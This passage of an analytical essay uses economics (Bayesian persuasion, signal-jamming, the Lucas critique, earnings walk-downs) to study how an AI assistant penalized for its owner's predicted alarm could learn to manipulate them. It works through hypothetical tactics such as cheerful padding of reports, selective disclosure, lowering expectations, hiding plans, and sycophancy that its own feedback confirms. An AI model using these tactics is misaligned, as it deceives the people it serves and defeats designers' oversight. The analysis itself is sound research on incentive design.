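Here ε is the most the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. The loss must curve upwards everywhere by at least γ (strong convexity), and β limits how quickly its slope can change as the model or the data change (smoothness). Each round of retraining then shrinks the distance to the stable model to at most εβ/γ of what it was. If any one of these conditions fails, retraining may not converge.

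The household assistant could easily violate them. Suppose it sends soothing messages whenever forecast alarm is at least 0.5, the messages always calm the owner completely, and without them the owner is always fully alarmed. If the forecaster predicts alarm of 1, the actual alarm is 0. After retraining on that result, it predicts 0, the actual alarm is 1, and the cycle repeats forever. One of the paper's counterexamples has this structure, with a tiny change in the forecast reversing the outcome.

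The framework also covers people who try to fool a classifier. In a simulation by Perdomo and colleagues, loan applicants changed details such as their number of credit lines to look less likely to default, without becoming more likely to repay. An assistant that writes "fully diversified" to lower the alarm its forecaster predicts is fooling the forecaster in the same way. Retraining can handle this if the details are hard enough to change that ε stays small.

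*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the convergence results by proving that any learning algorithm with sublinear regret converges to performative stability. Regret is how much worse an algorithm does in total than the best fixed model in hindsight, and it is sublinear if the average per round shrinks towards zero. The alternating forecaster's regret is not sublinear, because it is wrong by 1 every time, while a constant forecast of 0.5 would have been wrong by only 0.5 on the same outcomes.

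Stability is a poor goal for a penalty, although *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, describes it as the first goal for an algorithm that manages performative predictions. If an assistant always sends the articles, the owners really are calm, and the forecaster predicts 0.2, the forecast is stable but the savings are still at risk. Stability can mislead even as a standard of accuracy. Perdomo and colleagues showed that stable and optimal models are close when ε is small, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) discusses an example in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk when ε is between γ/2β and γ/β.

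### Steering by other people's forecasts

A penalized agent also acts on its forecast, which makes the forecast hard to check. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) describes a marketing department that forecasts poor sales, leading managers to offer discounts. If sales recover, nobody can tell from the figures whether the original forecast was sound. Similarly, whenever an assistant drops a plan because it predicts alarm, its designer cannot tell from the outcome whether the prediction was right.

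Central banks have considered steering by forecasts of inflation made by private firms. Woodford (1994), in *Nonstandard Indicators for Monetary Policy*, shows what can go wrong with a very small model. A private forecaster sees inflationary pressure s, which the bank cannot see. The bank sees the forecast f and takes action that lowers inflation by kf, so apart from unpredictable shocks

inflation = s − kf

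A forecaster who knows the bank's rule allows for the bank's response and publishes f = s/(1 + k). To bring inflation to zero, the bank needs kf = s, which requires k = 1 + k. No number satisfies this, so no equilibrium exists.

Suppose s is 3 points. If k is 1, the forecaster publishes 1.5, the bank removes 1.5 points and inflation is 1.5. The bank realizes that a forecast of 1.5 implies a pressure of 3, so it raises k to 2. The forecaster then publishes 1, and the bank removes only 2 points, which is again too little. If k is 99, the forecast is 0.03 and inflation is nearly zero, but a forecaster who mistakenly published 0.04 would make the bank remove 3.96 points instead of 2.97. Woodford considers this unattractive because it gives the forecaster extreme power over the economy.

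*Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (Bernanke and Woodford, 1997) reached a similar result in a fuller model with slowly adjusting prices and shocks to supply and demand. A central bank that strictly targets private forecasts typically leaves the economy without a rational expectations equilibrium. Looser rules based on forecasts often allow many equilibria, so the economy's path depends on what people happen to expect. For example, if the bank issues more money whenever interest rates rise, people who expect inflation can push up rates and cause the inflation they expected.

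An assistant would run into Woodford's problem if it asked its owner each month how worried they expect to be about their savings. An owner who trusts the assistant to drop any worrying plan will answer "not at all", so the assistant won't learn which plans to drop. A forecast conditional on a specific plan avoids this problem because it is about how the owner would react if the assistant carried out that plan.

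Relying only partly on other people's views also helps. In *Central Bank Forward Guidance and the Signal Value of Market Prices*, Morris and Shin (2018) model a central bank that sets policy by averaging a market signal with its own survey data. Traders want to match the bank's decision, so the more the bank relies on the market, the less the traders use their private information. In a numerical example, traders give that information a weight of about 0.67 if the bank ignores the market and 0 if it relies on the market alone. The bank does best by promising to give the market a weight of 0.63, which leaves the traders' private information a weight of 0.42. If it can't make a binding promise, it relies on the market more and learns less.

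### Beliefs that the agent's own conduct confirms

An agent's beliefs can also go wrong because it learns only from the results of its own actions. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes agents that choose among a limited set of models of the world, all of which may be wrong. Such an agent comes to favor the models that best fit the data its own policy generates, then chooses the action that is best according to those models. An action is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if always taking it produces data that support beliefs under which it is the best action.

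Xu and colleagues' first application is sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when the users are wrong. An AI system that cannot distinguish approval from accuracy may agree with a user, receive approval, and treat the approval as evidence that agreeing was right. They show that this can be a stable equilibrium, and that under other reward schemes the system switches back and forth between behaviors. In experiments on six families of language models, safe behavior occurred only within narrow ranges of the reward settings. The experiments covered sycophancy, hallucination and deception, so they support the general mechanism but don't show how often a penalty on forecast reactions would trigger it.

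The mechanism suggests that an assistant could keep soothing its owner even when this lowers its score. Suppose an assistant can only move money to the safe account, and μ is 10. It would score 5 by moving the money without comment and 4.5 by sending articles first. But it wrongly predicts that an owner who gets no articles would have an alarm of 0.4, which would reduce its score to 2. It therefore always sends articles, observes the alarm of 0.05 it predicted, and never collects the evidence that would correct its mistake. Removing the real incentive would not be enough to stop this assistant. The designer would also have to make it try sending no articles, or give it data from owners who received none.

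### Modeling what stays fixed

The usual remedy for the Lucas critique is to model the things that stay fixed when the policy changes and derive people's behavior from them. In the Phillips-curve model, b depends on tastes and technology, and τ² depends on how prices vary between markets, so monetary policy should not change either. The policy determines average inflation π and the variance σ². An economist who knows b and τ² can therefore work out the output equation for any rule that people understand.

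*Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* describes an early way to do this with existing models. It simulates different rates of money growth in two models of the American economy, letting people's expectations respond to each rate instead of carrying over the old ones.

The designer of an AI agent can hold the objective and the available plans fixed and recompute the best plan with the penalty included. In the savings example, this reveals the problem before deployment if the designer has thought of the articles. The designer may also keep changing the penalty in response to what the assistant does. Grossman's *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* reports a similar objection from Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon, that the standard remedy is itself open to the Lucas critique. Grossman's answer is to also model how policymakers choose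 their policies.

The remedy is harder to apply to owners. A model might treat their dislike of losing money as fixed and derive how they will react to articles they have come to expect. Economists can often assume that tastes are stable because monetary policy isn't aimed at changing them. But an assistant could reduce its owner's alarm by making the owner more tolerant of losses, which would change the dislike that the model treats as fixed.

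Lucas thought economists could forecast how people respond to rules they know and understand, but nobody could forecast responses to policies designed to fool them. He concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence". If an assistant explained to its owner when and why it sends articles, the designer would have a better chance of predicting the owner's response, and the assistant would find it harder to influence the owner covertly.

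Another option is to ask people about causes instead of outcomes. Woolsey (2011) reports in *Bernanke and Woodford on Targeting the Forecast* that Bernanke and Woodford would let a central bank enter private estimates of economic shocks into its own model. An assistant could similarly ask how much money its owner can afford to lose, which depends less on what the owner expects the assistant to do. Woolsey objects that the bank's model may be wrong and that forecasters disagree about the true one, so a bank should also give some weight to forecasts it thinks are mistaken. A designer's model of an owner may also be wrong, so the same caution applies.

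### How much the critique matters in practice

The evidence from economics is mixed. Lucas thought the critique only occasionally matters for short-term forecasts, though a tax change that people know to be temporary can alter their spending at once. He noted that estimated Phillips curves had roughly predicted the first phase of the inflation then under way, but not the later shift to a worse trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Many Keynesian economists attributed the combination of high inflation and high unemployment in the 1970s mainly to other causes.

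Forecasting relations do break down. In *What Policymakers Can Learn from Asset Prices* (2004), Ben Bernanke, then a Federal Reserve governor, cited research by James Stock and Mark Watson which found that simple forecasting relations are typically quite unstable. He presumed that this reflected changes in the structure of the economy and in the shocks that hit it, as well as changes in policy. Woodford describes a study in which commodity prices helped to fit past inflation in seven industrial countries but did not improve forecasts for later years. Neither finding shows how much of the instability came from people adapting to policy.

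Woodford thinks economists sometimes apply the critique too broadly. He expects it to matter most when an indicator works through people's expectations, and less when it directly reflects the causes of inflation. By that standard, old data should predict how owners react to losing their insurance better than how they react to reassurance. Losing insurance is bad for them whatever they expect of the assistant, but the effect of a soothing message depends on why they think the assistant sent it.

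## Does the incentive survive when people see through it?

If the owner knows the assistant's whole policy and updates by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, the assistant cannot mislead the owner on average. It can still lower some penalties by choosing what the owner finds out. It may also have to keep distorting its reports even when the distortion no longer fools anyone.

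### The constraint from Bayes' rule

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) studied a sender who can influence a receiver's decision only by providing information. The sender chooses a signal, which is a rule for how likely each message is in each state of the world. The receiver sees the rule, gets a message and then acts. The sender can't change or hide the message. In their main example, a prosecutor decides which forensic tests to run and whom to subpoena, but must by law report the full results.

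The household assistant is in this position if it decides which checks to run on a plan and the owner automatically receives the results. Suppose both of them start out thinking that the plan has a 0.3 chance of being safe. This is the prior, and the owner's probability after a message is the posterior. The average posterior must equal the prior:

Σ P(message) × P(safe | message) = P(safe)

Each term on the left is the probability that the plan is safe and a given message comes out, so the terms for all possible messages add up to the probability that the plan is safe. If a message that comes out half the time raises the owner's belief to 0.5, the other messages must therefore lower it to 0.1 on average. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that Bayes' rule imposes no other limit, so some signal can produce any distribution of posteriors whose average equals the prior.

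### What each shape of penalty rewards

Whether the assistant can use this freedom depends on how the penalty varies with the owner's posterior p. The table gives the average penalty for four shapes of the penalty function. The mixed report is reassuring for every safe plan and for three in seven unsafe ones.

| Penalty R | Say nothing | Reveal everything | Mixed report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: 1 − p | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
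| Squared change: (p − 0.3)² | 0 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Threshold: 1 if p is below 0.5, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Uncertainty: p(1 − p) | 0.21 | 0 | 0.15 |

The average of a linear penalty depends only on the average of p, which is 0.3 whatever the assistant reveals. The assistant can therefore lower the average penalty by choosing safer plans, but not by choosing what to reveal. If 80% of its plans were safe and the owner knew this, the average penalty would fall from 0.7 to 0.2. So with a fully informed Bayesian owner, a linear penalty does what the designer wants.

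The average squared change in the owner's belief is the variance of the owner's posterior. Its minimum is zero, which it reaches only if the belief never changes, so the assistant does best by saying nothing, even about a carbon monoxide leak.

With the threshold penalty, the owner stays calm if they think the plan is at least 50% likely to be safe. Out of 100 plans, 30 are safe. If the assistant reveals everything, the owner is calm about those 30. With the mixed report, the assistant sends the reassuring message for the 30 safe plans and 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. An owner who gets this message knows that half of such plans are safe, so p is exactly 0.5 and they stay calm. They are now calm about 60 plans instead of 30, even though they know exactly how the assistant designed the report.

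No signal does better. If the owner is calm with probability q, their average posterior is at least 0.5q, and this can't exceed 0.3, so q is at most 0.6. The best signal has two features that Kamenica and Gentzkow found more generally. An alarmed owner is certain that the plan is unsafe, because any safe plans that got the alarming message could instead have allowed more unsafe plans to get the calming one. A calm owner is only just confident enough to be calm, because any extra confidence would have left room for more unsafe plans in the calming message.

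The mixed report is useless to the owner. An owner who rejected all 100 plans without reading anything would be right about 70 of them. An owner who accepted the 60 plans with the reassuring message and rejected the other 40 would be right about 30 of the accepted plans and all of the rejected ones, which is also 70.

For other shapes, one can plot the agent's score against the owner's posterior. If the curve is concave, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points never passes above it, the agent does best by revealing nothing. If the curve is convex, meaning that such a line never passes below it, the agent does best by revealing everything. The penalty is subtracted from the agent's score, so a convex penalty such as the squared change gives a concave score. A penalty on uncertainty gives a convex score, and it is the only one of the four that gives the assistant a reason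 to tell the owner everything. But this penalty does not depend on whether the plan is safe, so the assistant loses nothing when the owner is certain of disaster.

Threshold penalties are probably common. A designer who penalizes complaints, vetoes or bad ratings is penalizing a yes-or-no action that people usually take once their worry passes some level. Kamenica and Gentzkow showed that the sender gains from persuasion whenever the receiver has finitely many actions and the sender has some information worth sharing.

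### Two conditions behind the result

The assistant gains from the mixed report only because it has to pass on whatever message comes out. If it could choose the message after seeing whether the plan was safe, it would always send the reassuring one. The owner would know this and ignore the message, so p would stay at 0.3 and the average penalty would be 1 instead of 0.4. Requiring the assistant to report its test results honestly therefore makes it more persuasive, because it can still choose which tests to run.

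The calculation also assumes that both sides start from the same prior. Alonso and Câmara's *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* describes a politician who wants a bureaucrat to put more effort into a policy. In this example, no experiment raises the bureaucrat's effort on average if the two share a prior. The paper then examines what happens if their priors differ.

Suppose the owner gives the plan a 0.3 chance of being safe and the assistant gives it 0.9. The assistant expects a conclusive test to move the owner's belief to 1 with probability 0.9 and to 0 otherwise, so the owner's expected belief after the test is 0.9. The assistant therefore expects the test to lower the linear penalty from 0.7 to 0.1, and the penalty rewards it for providing honest evidence. If the owner's estimate were 0.9 and the assistant's were 0.3, the assistant would expect the same test to raise the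 penalty from 0.1 to 0.7 and would avoid running it. So even a linear penalty can reward an assistant for keeping an overconfident owner ignorant.

### Signal-jamming

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the receiver sees which rule the sender chose. But people often know what an agent tends to do without being able to see whether it did so this time. The agent may then secretly raise a signal that others use to judge something hidden. Economists call this signal-jamming.

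Bengt Holmström's career-concerns model is an early example of an incentive that survives when people see through it. Employers can't observe a manager's ability, so they infer it from output, which depends on ability, effort and luck. Managers work harder to look more able, and employers allow for this by subtracting the effort they expect. Suppose employers expect effort to add 3 units and see an output of 10. They attribute the other 7 to ability and luck. If the same manager had made no effort, output would have been 7, and employers would still have subtracted 3 and attributed only 4 to ability and luck. *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects some errors in Holmström's mathematics but leaves the results qualitatively the same.

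In Holmström's model the managers at least produce more. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, applied the idea to managers who jam the signal in ways that harm the firm. Investors use a firm's current earnings to forecast its later earnings. Managers who care about the share price can raise current earnings by giving up good investments that outsiders can't easily see, such as extra staff to look after clients. Stein showed that managers do this even when investors aren't fooled. Many economists had thought that managers would have no reason to do it in a rational stock market, because investors would see through it.

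In the model, managers bring forward an amount of income b, and the firm loses c(b) the next year. They continue until the loss from the last dollar, c′(b), satisfies

c′(b) = (1 + r)/(1 − s) × (1 + sa/r)

Here r is the discount rate, s is the fraction of their shares that managers sell at the market price, and a is the weight that investors' forecasts give to current earnings. If r is 10% and managers sell no shares, they stop boosting current earnings when an extra dollar today costs the firm $1.10 next year, which is the efficient point. If they sell a tenth of their shares and a is 0.5, they continue until an extra dollar today costs the firm about $1.83 next year.

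Investors work out b and subtract it, so their forecasts are correct on average. But each manager has to take the investors' estimate of b as given. If one manager stopped inflating earnings, investors would still subtract the usual amount and conclude that the firm was doing badly. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would do better by cooperating but each gains by defecting. Everyone would be better off if no manager inflated earnings and no investor expected it, but if investors expected honest earnings, managers would fool them.

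An invented example shows how a penalty on forecast alarm can trap an assistant in the same way. The assistant's work this month is worth 6 points, and it has to write the owner a report. Padding the report so that it sounds more cheerful than the facts justify loses 1 point. The owner judges the household's finances from the report and allows for the padding they expect:

alarm = 0.3 − 0.2(c − cᵉ)

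Here c is 1 if the assistant pads the report and 0 if it doesn't, and cᵉ is the value of c the owner expects. When μ is 10, the assistant's scores are as follows.

| | Owner expects a plain report | Owner expects padding |
|---|---|---|
| Plain report | 6 − 3 = 3 | 6 − 5 = 1 |
| Padded report | 5 − 1 = 4 | 5 − 3 = 2 |

The assistant still has a reason to pad even after the owner sees through it, because padding scores one point more whatever the owner expects. But once the owner expects padding, their alarm returns to 0.3, and the assistant ends up with 2 points instead of the 3 it could have had if both sides had trusted plain reports. In this example, padding raises the assistant's score whenever 0.2μ is greater than 1, regardless of cᵉ.

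The incentive would disappear if the owner could see whether the assistant had padded this particular report. Then cᵉ would always equal c, alarm would be 0.3 either way, and the plain report would score 3 points to the padded report's 2. Knowing how assistants usually behave therefore doesn't remove the incentive unless people can also notice when one behaves differently, for example by comparing its report with the account statements.

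Training could easily produce the trap. A developer who trains an assistant on many households would try small variations in tone, each affecting only a few reports. Owners would base their expectations on all the reports they had read before, so any one variation would hardly change those expectations. The padded version would therefore score higher in each comparison, even if padding every report gained nothing.

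The incentive also weakens when people pay less attention to the signal. Stein points out that the current earnings of a start-up with an unfinished product reveal little about its future, so a is small and its managers are under less pressure. With μ at 10, the assistant would stop padding if the owner gave the report's tone so little weight that padding moved their alarm by only 0.05. But then a worrying report would also have little effect on the owner.

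Jamming is hard to detect from the outside. Stein discusses research that found that share prices rise when firms announce new investments. The economist Michael Jensen took this as evidence that managers have no reason to cut investment to please the market. Stein replied that managers who reject too many projects announce only very good ones, so the market is right to welcome the announcements. He added that managers are least likely to sacrifice the investments that show up most clearly in a firm's accounts. Similarly, a designer who checks an assistant's reports for false statements might find none, because the assistant would pad them through tone and emphasis.

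### Utility that depends on beliefs

Standard game theory has trouble describing a penalty on someone's mental state, because it attaches utility to outcomes, such as who gets how much money. Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti introduced psychological game theory in 1989 to let utility depend on beliefs too. *Dynamic psychological games* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2009) extended the theory, which covers emotions, concern for other people's opinions, and the wish to repay kindness. The household assistant's objective fits this framework.

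In a later survey, Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2020), in *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory*, give the example of a traveler who feels guilty if she tips a taxi driver less than the driver expects. If she has M dollars, tips t and the driver expects τ, her utility is

(M − t) − θ max(τ − t, 0)

Money corresponds to the task value u, the driver's disappointment to the penalty term R, and θ to its weight μ. If θ is greater than 1, the passenger tips what the driver expects. If she has $20, the driver expects a $5 tip, and θ is 2, her utility is 15 if she tips $5 and 10 if she tips nothing. But if she could pay $1 to make the driver expect nothing, she would keep $19 and feel no guilt. An agent that dislikes disappointing people can therefore gain by lowering their expectations first.

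Such an agent also cares what people learn when everything is over, whereas in standard game theory, information that arrives after the last move can't change what players do. Battigalli and Dufwenberg describe a model by the economist Douglas Bernheim in which people choose how bright their clothes are. Each has a favorite brightness but wants others to think their taste is average. If nobody can observe tastes directly, everyone may wear the same average color. If tastes become public afterwards, conforming achieves nothing and people wear what they like. Telling the owner the full truth at the end of each month could therefore change how the assistant behaves during the month.

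### Experiments on lowering expectations

Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, tested whether people will pay to keep others from expecting anything. They used the dictator game, in which one participant, the dictator, divides $10 with an anonymous receiver who has no say. After the dictators had decided how much to give, the researchers offered them $9 to leave. If a dictator accepted, the receiver got nothing and never heard about the game.

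Dictators who cared only about how much money each person got should have refused to leave the game for $9, because by staying they could keep all $10, or keep $9 and give the receiver $1. Yet 20 of 61 dictators took the $9, including 17 of the 43 who had planned to give something away. In another version, the receiver would never learn about the game even if the dictator stayed, and would get any gift as an unexplained extra payment. Only 1 of 24 dictators left that game, so most of those who left the ordinary game probably did so because of what the receiver would think.

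This shows that some people will pay to manage another person's expectations when their own utility seems to depend on those expectations. It doesn't show that the method works on people who see through it, because the receivers didn't know there was a game and had no reason to suspect anything. Leaving the game was also closer to concealment than to persuasion.

*Managing expectations* (Lindstädt and Staton, 2011) presents a theoretical model of underpromising, a tactic that people can see through. For example, before the 1960 West Virginia primary, John F. Kennedy publicly predicted that he would get less than 50% of the vote, though his private polls gave him about 60%. In the model, a performer of high or low quality makes a promise, and an observer decides whether to pay for a trial performance. The observer knows that performers choose their promises strategically, but still enjoys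 a performance that beats the promise and dislikes one that falls short.

Underpromising benefits a performer if the observer will watch the trial anyway. But when good performers are common and the penalty for falling short is neither very high nor very low, the observer ignores anyone who promises little. Good performers then have to promise a lot and risk disappointing the observer. An assistant that attached gloomy warnings to all its plans might reduce its owner's later disappointment, but the owner might also stop approving the plans.

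The evidence that expectations affect behavior at all is mixed. In *Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006), participants kept their promises in a way that fits guilt aversion, the wish to avoid letting others down. However, people who plan to be generous may assume that others expect generosity. Tore Ellingsen and colleagues avoided this problem in 2010 by telling dictators what their receivers actually expected, and found no correlation between those expectations and what the dictators gave.

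Khalmetski, Ockenfels and Werner (2015), in *Surprising Gifts*, repeated that experiment but asked each dictator how much they would give at many levels of receiver expectation. Some gave more when the receiver expected more, to avoid disappointing them, while others gave more when the receiver expected less, because they liked to surprise people. These opposite responses canceled out in the average. Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, had people make promises and changed their beliefs about what the other person expected, which significantly changed how they behaved.

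*Guilt and Fairness* (Stringhi, 2026), a newer experiment, suggests that a dislike of unequal outcomes causes some of the behavior that researchers have attributed to guilt. In the experiment's game, one player can trust another, who then decides whether to share. Guilt aversion and a dislike of unequal outcomes predicted opposite effects from giving the first player more money at the start. When Stringhi doubled that amount, the second players' rate of sharing fell from 44.1% to 20.3%, which supports the inequality explanation. This matters less for AI agents than for people, because nobody has to infer from an experiment whether an assistant's objective contains a penalty on beliefs.

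### People who don't see through it

Kamenica (2019) describes Bayesian persuasion as a theory of people who understand how information is generated and respond to it rationally. Many owners will do neither. Suppose the assistant sends a reassuring message about every plan, but the owner wrongly believes that only one in seven unsafe plans gets one. The owner applies Bayes' rule correctly and gets a posterior of 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75 that a plan is safe. They are calm about all 100 plans, up from 60 when they knew the policy. The linear penalty falls from 0.7 to 0.25, so it no longer protects against manipulation.

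The assistant would still lose points under the squared penalty, because the owner's belief moves from 0.3 to 0.75. Saying nothing minimizes that penalty however badly people reason, as long as nothing else changes their belief. But if the plan itself would change their belief, the assistant has a reason to hide the plan.

In the monthly report example, a trusting owner always expects a plain report. The assistant gains one point by padding the report, the same as it does with a suspicious owner. But the trusting owner's alarm falls from 0.3 to 0.1, so they may overlook a real problem with their finances, while the suspicious owner's judgment is as accurate as before.

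Uncertainty about the owner can also make persuasion fail. Robertson studies a judge who minds convicting an innocent person more than they value a correct verdict. The prosecutor can benefit from persuasion even if the judge's aversion to wrongful conviction is extreme, but only if the prosecutor doesn't underestimate it. In the threshold example, an owner who needs a posterior of 0.6 to stay calm would be calm about at most 50 of the 100 plans. An assistant that thought 0.5 was enough would send its usual mixed report, and the owner would be alarmed about all 100. An assistant that is unsure of the threshold would therefore do better to overestimate it and include fewer unsafe plans in the reassuring message.

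Working out the best signal also requires a list of everything that might be true. A contributor to an online discussion of persuasive AI, also titled *Bayesian persuasion*, expected this list to be practically impossible to write in most cases. That would make it hard for a designer to calculate in advance how an assistant will slant its reports. The assistant may not need the list, since it could learn through trial and error in training which ways of reporting earn more reward.

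## What do firms and landowners do when forecasts count against them?

Economists have studied what companies and landowners do when they learn that a forecast may soon cost them money. Company managers talk down the forecasts that investors will judge them by, and firms give money to charities that advise regulators. Some landowners cut down trees before a protected bird can settle in them. Some polluters clean up before anyone passes a law, which is the kind of response the designer of a penalty hopes for.

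### Talking down earnings forecasts

Financial analysts forecast how much profit a company will earn per share each quarter. When the company announces its earnings, investors compare them with the latest forecasts. Suppose analysts expect $1.00 a share and the managers know earnings will be $0.97. If the managers say nothing, the company will miss the forecast by 3 cents. If they hint at a weak quarter and analysts lower their forecast to $0.96, the company will beat it by a cent with the same earnings.

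This is the closest human parallel to a penalty on a predicted mental state, because the managers can shape the belief that the penalty depends on. The taxi passenger could do the same by paying a dollar to make her driver expect no tip. *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts* (Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki, 2004) describes earlier research on the size of the penalty, which found that a company's share price falls more when earnings miss the forecast than it rises when they beat it by the same amount. Companies that beat the latest forecast also have higher share prices, even if analysts had only recently lowered that forecast.

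Analysts have their own reasons to cooperate. They depend on managers for information, and their employers may want the company's investment banking business.

Richardson and colleagues reasoned that managers should care most about the share price when they are about to sell shares. By 1997, about 80% of companies banned insiders (executives and directors) from trading at certain times, typically in the two months before an earnings announcement. Insiders therefore tend to sell just after an announcement. The researchers combined analysts' forecasts with records of insiders' trades for 53,653 company-quarters between 1984 and 2001.

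| Outcome | Insiders were net sellers after the announcement | Other quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Company met or beat the final forecast | 66% | 54% |
| Forecast started too high, but company met or beat the final one (share of quarters that started too high) | 27% | 21% |

Larger, faster-growing and more profitable companies beat forecasts more often, and their insiders also sell more. After controlling for these differences, Richardson and colleagues still found that insider selling was associated with a 21% higher probability of each outcome. Companies about to issue new shares showed a similar but weaker pattern.

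In the 1980s, earnings forecasts typically started too high and came down, but were still too high when the company announced its results. In the 1990s, the median forecast ended about a cent too low. Meanwhile, companies were paying executives much more in stock options, and in 1991 regulators dropped a rule that made executives wait six months before selling shares bought with those options. Both changes gave executives more reason to care about the share price on a particular date.

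Companies also have motives besides insider selling to meet or beat forecasts. Dawn Matsumoto found in 2002 that they were more likely to do so if they faced a high risk of lawsuits or relied heavily on the trust of customers and other outsiders. Richardson and colleagues later confirmed this, and found that insider selling still mattered after accounting for these factors.

### Who lowers the forecasts?

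The main weakness of this evidence is that Richardson and colleagues could not observe the managers' hints, so insiders might simply have been selling after good news. The second row of the table makes this less likely, because it covers quarters in which analysts started too high and then came down too far. But bad news in the middle of a quarter followed by good news at the end would produce the same pattern.

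Analysts may also lower their forecasts without a hint from managers. Ke and Yu (2006) found that analysts whose forecasts started too high and ended too low were less likely to lose their jobs, and concluded that analysts use this bias to get better access to managers. In that case, managers benefit from the low forecasts without having to influence them.

Better evidence on the managers' part comes from Japan, where listed companies have to publish forecasts and also give the government confidential ones. *How and Why Do Managers Use Public Forecasts to Guide the Market?* (Charoenwong, Kimura and Kwan, 2020) compared the two. Both were too optimistic on average, but the public forecasts were less so. Managers' ignorance can't easily explain that gap, because both forecasts came from the same company. The public forecasts were more pessimistic at companies where shareholders exerted more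 pressure or executives earned more of their pay in bonuses. This pessimism lowered investors' expectations, and it predicted higher later pay for executives but not for ordinary employees.

A company that guides forecasts down also gives investors bad news. Rees and Twedt (2010) point out that some studies find that a company's share price falls when it warns investors, which makes the net benefit of guiding forecasts down ambiguous. They also discuss a study by Jennifer Tucker, who argued that companies that warn tend to have more bad news of other kinds. Once Tucker allowed for this, their shares did no worse than those of companies that kept quiet.

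Managers may also try to hide what they are doing. In the theoretical model in *Expectations Management* (Versano and Trueman, 2013), managers lower analysts' forecasts only through private hints, and they make their public forecasts too optimistic so that investors are less likely to suspect the hints. The Japanese evidence fits this poorly, because managers there lowered expectations in public. In the United States, Regulation Fair Disclosure has restricted private hints since October 2000. Richardson and colleagues thought it might limit the practice but noted that insiders announcing earnings still don't have to reveal that they plan to sell shares.

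Managers could also beat a forecast by using accounting choices to inflate reported earnings. According to *Short-term earnings guidance and accrual-based earnings management*, companies that give earnings guidance do this no more than others, and possibly less. Talking down a forecast may therefore sometimes replace another kind of manipulation rather than honest effort.

### Donations and comments on regulations

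Before a US federal agency adopts a rule, it usually has to publish a draft, invite public comments and consider them. An official who reads a bank's objection to a lending rule will take into account that the bank has a stake in the rule. The official will give the same objection more weight if it comes from a housing charity that the official thinks is independent.

Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) investigated in *Hall of Mirrors* whether companies get this kind of support from nonprofits they donate to. They matched the tax records of corporate foundations with comments on federal rules from 2003 to 2016. Their sample included 892 large companies and about 11,000 nonprofits that had received corporate grants.

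In an average year, a given company and a given nonprofit had a 0.175% chance of commenting on the same rule. If the company had donated to the nonprofit that year or the year before, the chance was 0.133 percentage points higher, an increase of 76%. The estimate compares each pair with itself at other times, so a lasting interest in the same subjects cannot explain it. After allowing for changes in how active each company and nonprofit was, the increase fell to 46%. In that stricter test, donations made the year after the comments had no such association.

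The evidence on what the nonprofits wrote is weaker. After a donation, the donor's and recipient's comments were more similar in wording by about 6% of a standard deviation, a small effect barely distinguishable from chance. Bertrand and colleagues also used a list of negative words to measure how critical each comment was. Donors and recipients did not systematically take opposite sides, but their comments were no closer in tone than those of other pairs.

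Agencies seem to pay attention to this support. When an agency publishes a final rule, it discusses the comments it received. If a recent recipient of a company's money had also commented, that discussion was 16% of a standard deviation more similar to the company's own comment. In these cases, agencies that regularly name commenters also mentioned the company about 33% more often. Controlling for the company's spending on lobbying the agency barely changed these results, but a company can also approach an agency in ways that leave no public record.

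The main dispute is about what companies get for donating to nonprofits. Bertrand and colleagues contrast two possible explanations, that nonprofits change their comments in return for money, or that companies fund nonprofits that already agree with them and could not otherwise afford to comment.

Some cases look like the former. Bertrand and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that the Florida conference of the NAACP, a civil rights organization, received $225,000 from a power company. In 2014, the organization filed comments with the state regulator that repeated the company's lobbying materials word for word. The regulator cited those comments when it sided with the power companies and cut its energy-efficiency goals by 90%. The organization's director later said it had been clear that the money depended on supporting the companies' position. But such cases became public through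 leaks, lawsuits and journalism, so they don't show how common the practice is.

The regulator can be misled even if every nonprofit writes what it believes. Suppose ten charities care about a rule, five support it, five oppose it, and none can afford to comment. A company that dislikes the rule pays for the five opponents' comments. The regulator then reads five sincere objections and no support, and may conclude that charities oppose the rule. This is selective disclosure in which the company chooses who speaks instead of which facts to mention.

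The companies gave about $251 million a year to nonprofits that commented on the same rules as they did, equal to 47% of what they spent lobbying the same agencies. Much of that money probably had nothing to do with regulation. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* that about 6.3% of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated.

### Cutting trees before the woodpeckers arrive

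The red-cockaded woodpecker is an endangered bird that nests in old pine trees in the southeastern United States. The Endangered Species Act forbids landowners to damage its habitat, but only if the bird lives on their land, so they can legally cut down pines that woodpeckers have not yet occupied. In a 1996 guide, the National Association of Home Builders told developers that the surest way to avoid the law was to keep their land uninhabitable for protected species.

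Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, worked out when an owner gains from cutting early. Their condition can be written as

γδ(B − A) > C

Here γ is the probability that woodpeckers will settle on the land, and δ is the probability that the government will then find them. B is the timber's value at the best time to harvest, A is what the owner could still earn under the restrictions (for instance, by selling pine needles as mulch), and C is what the owner loses by harvesting too soon.

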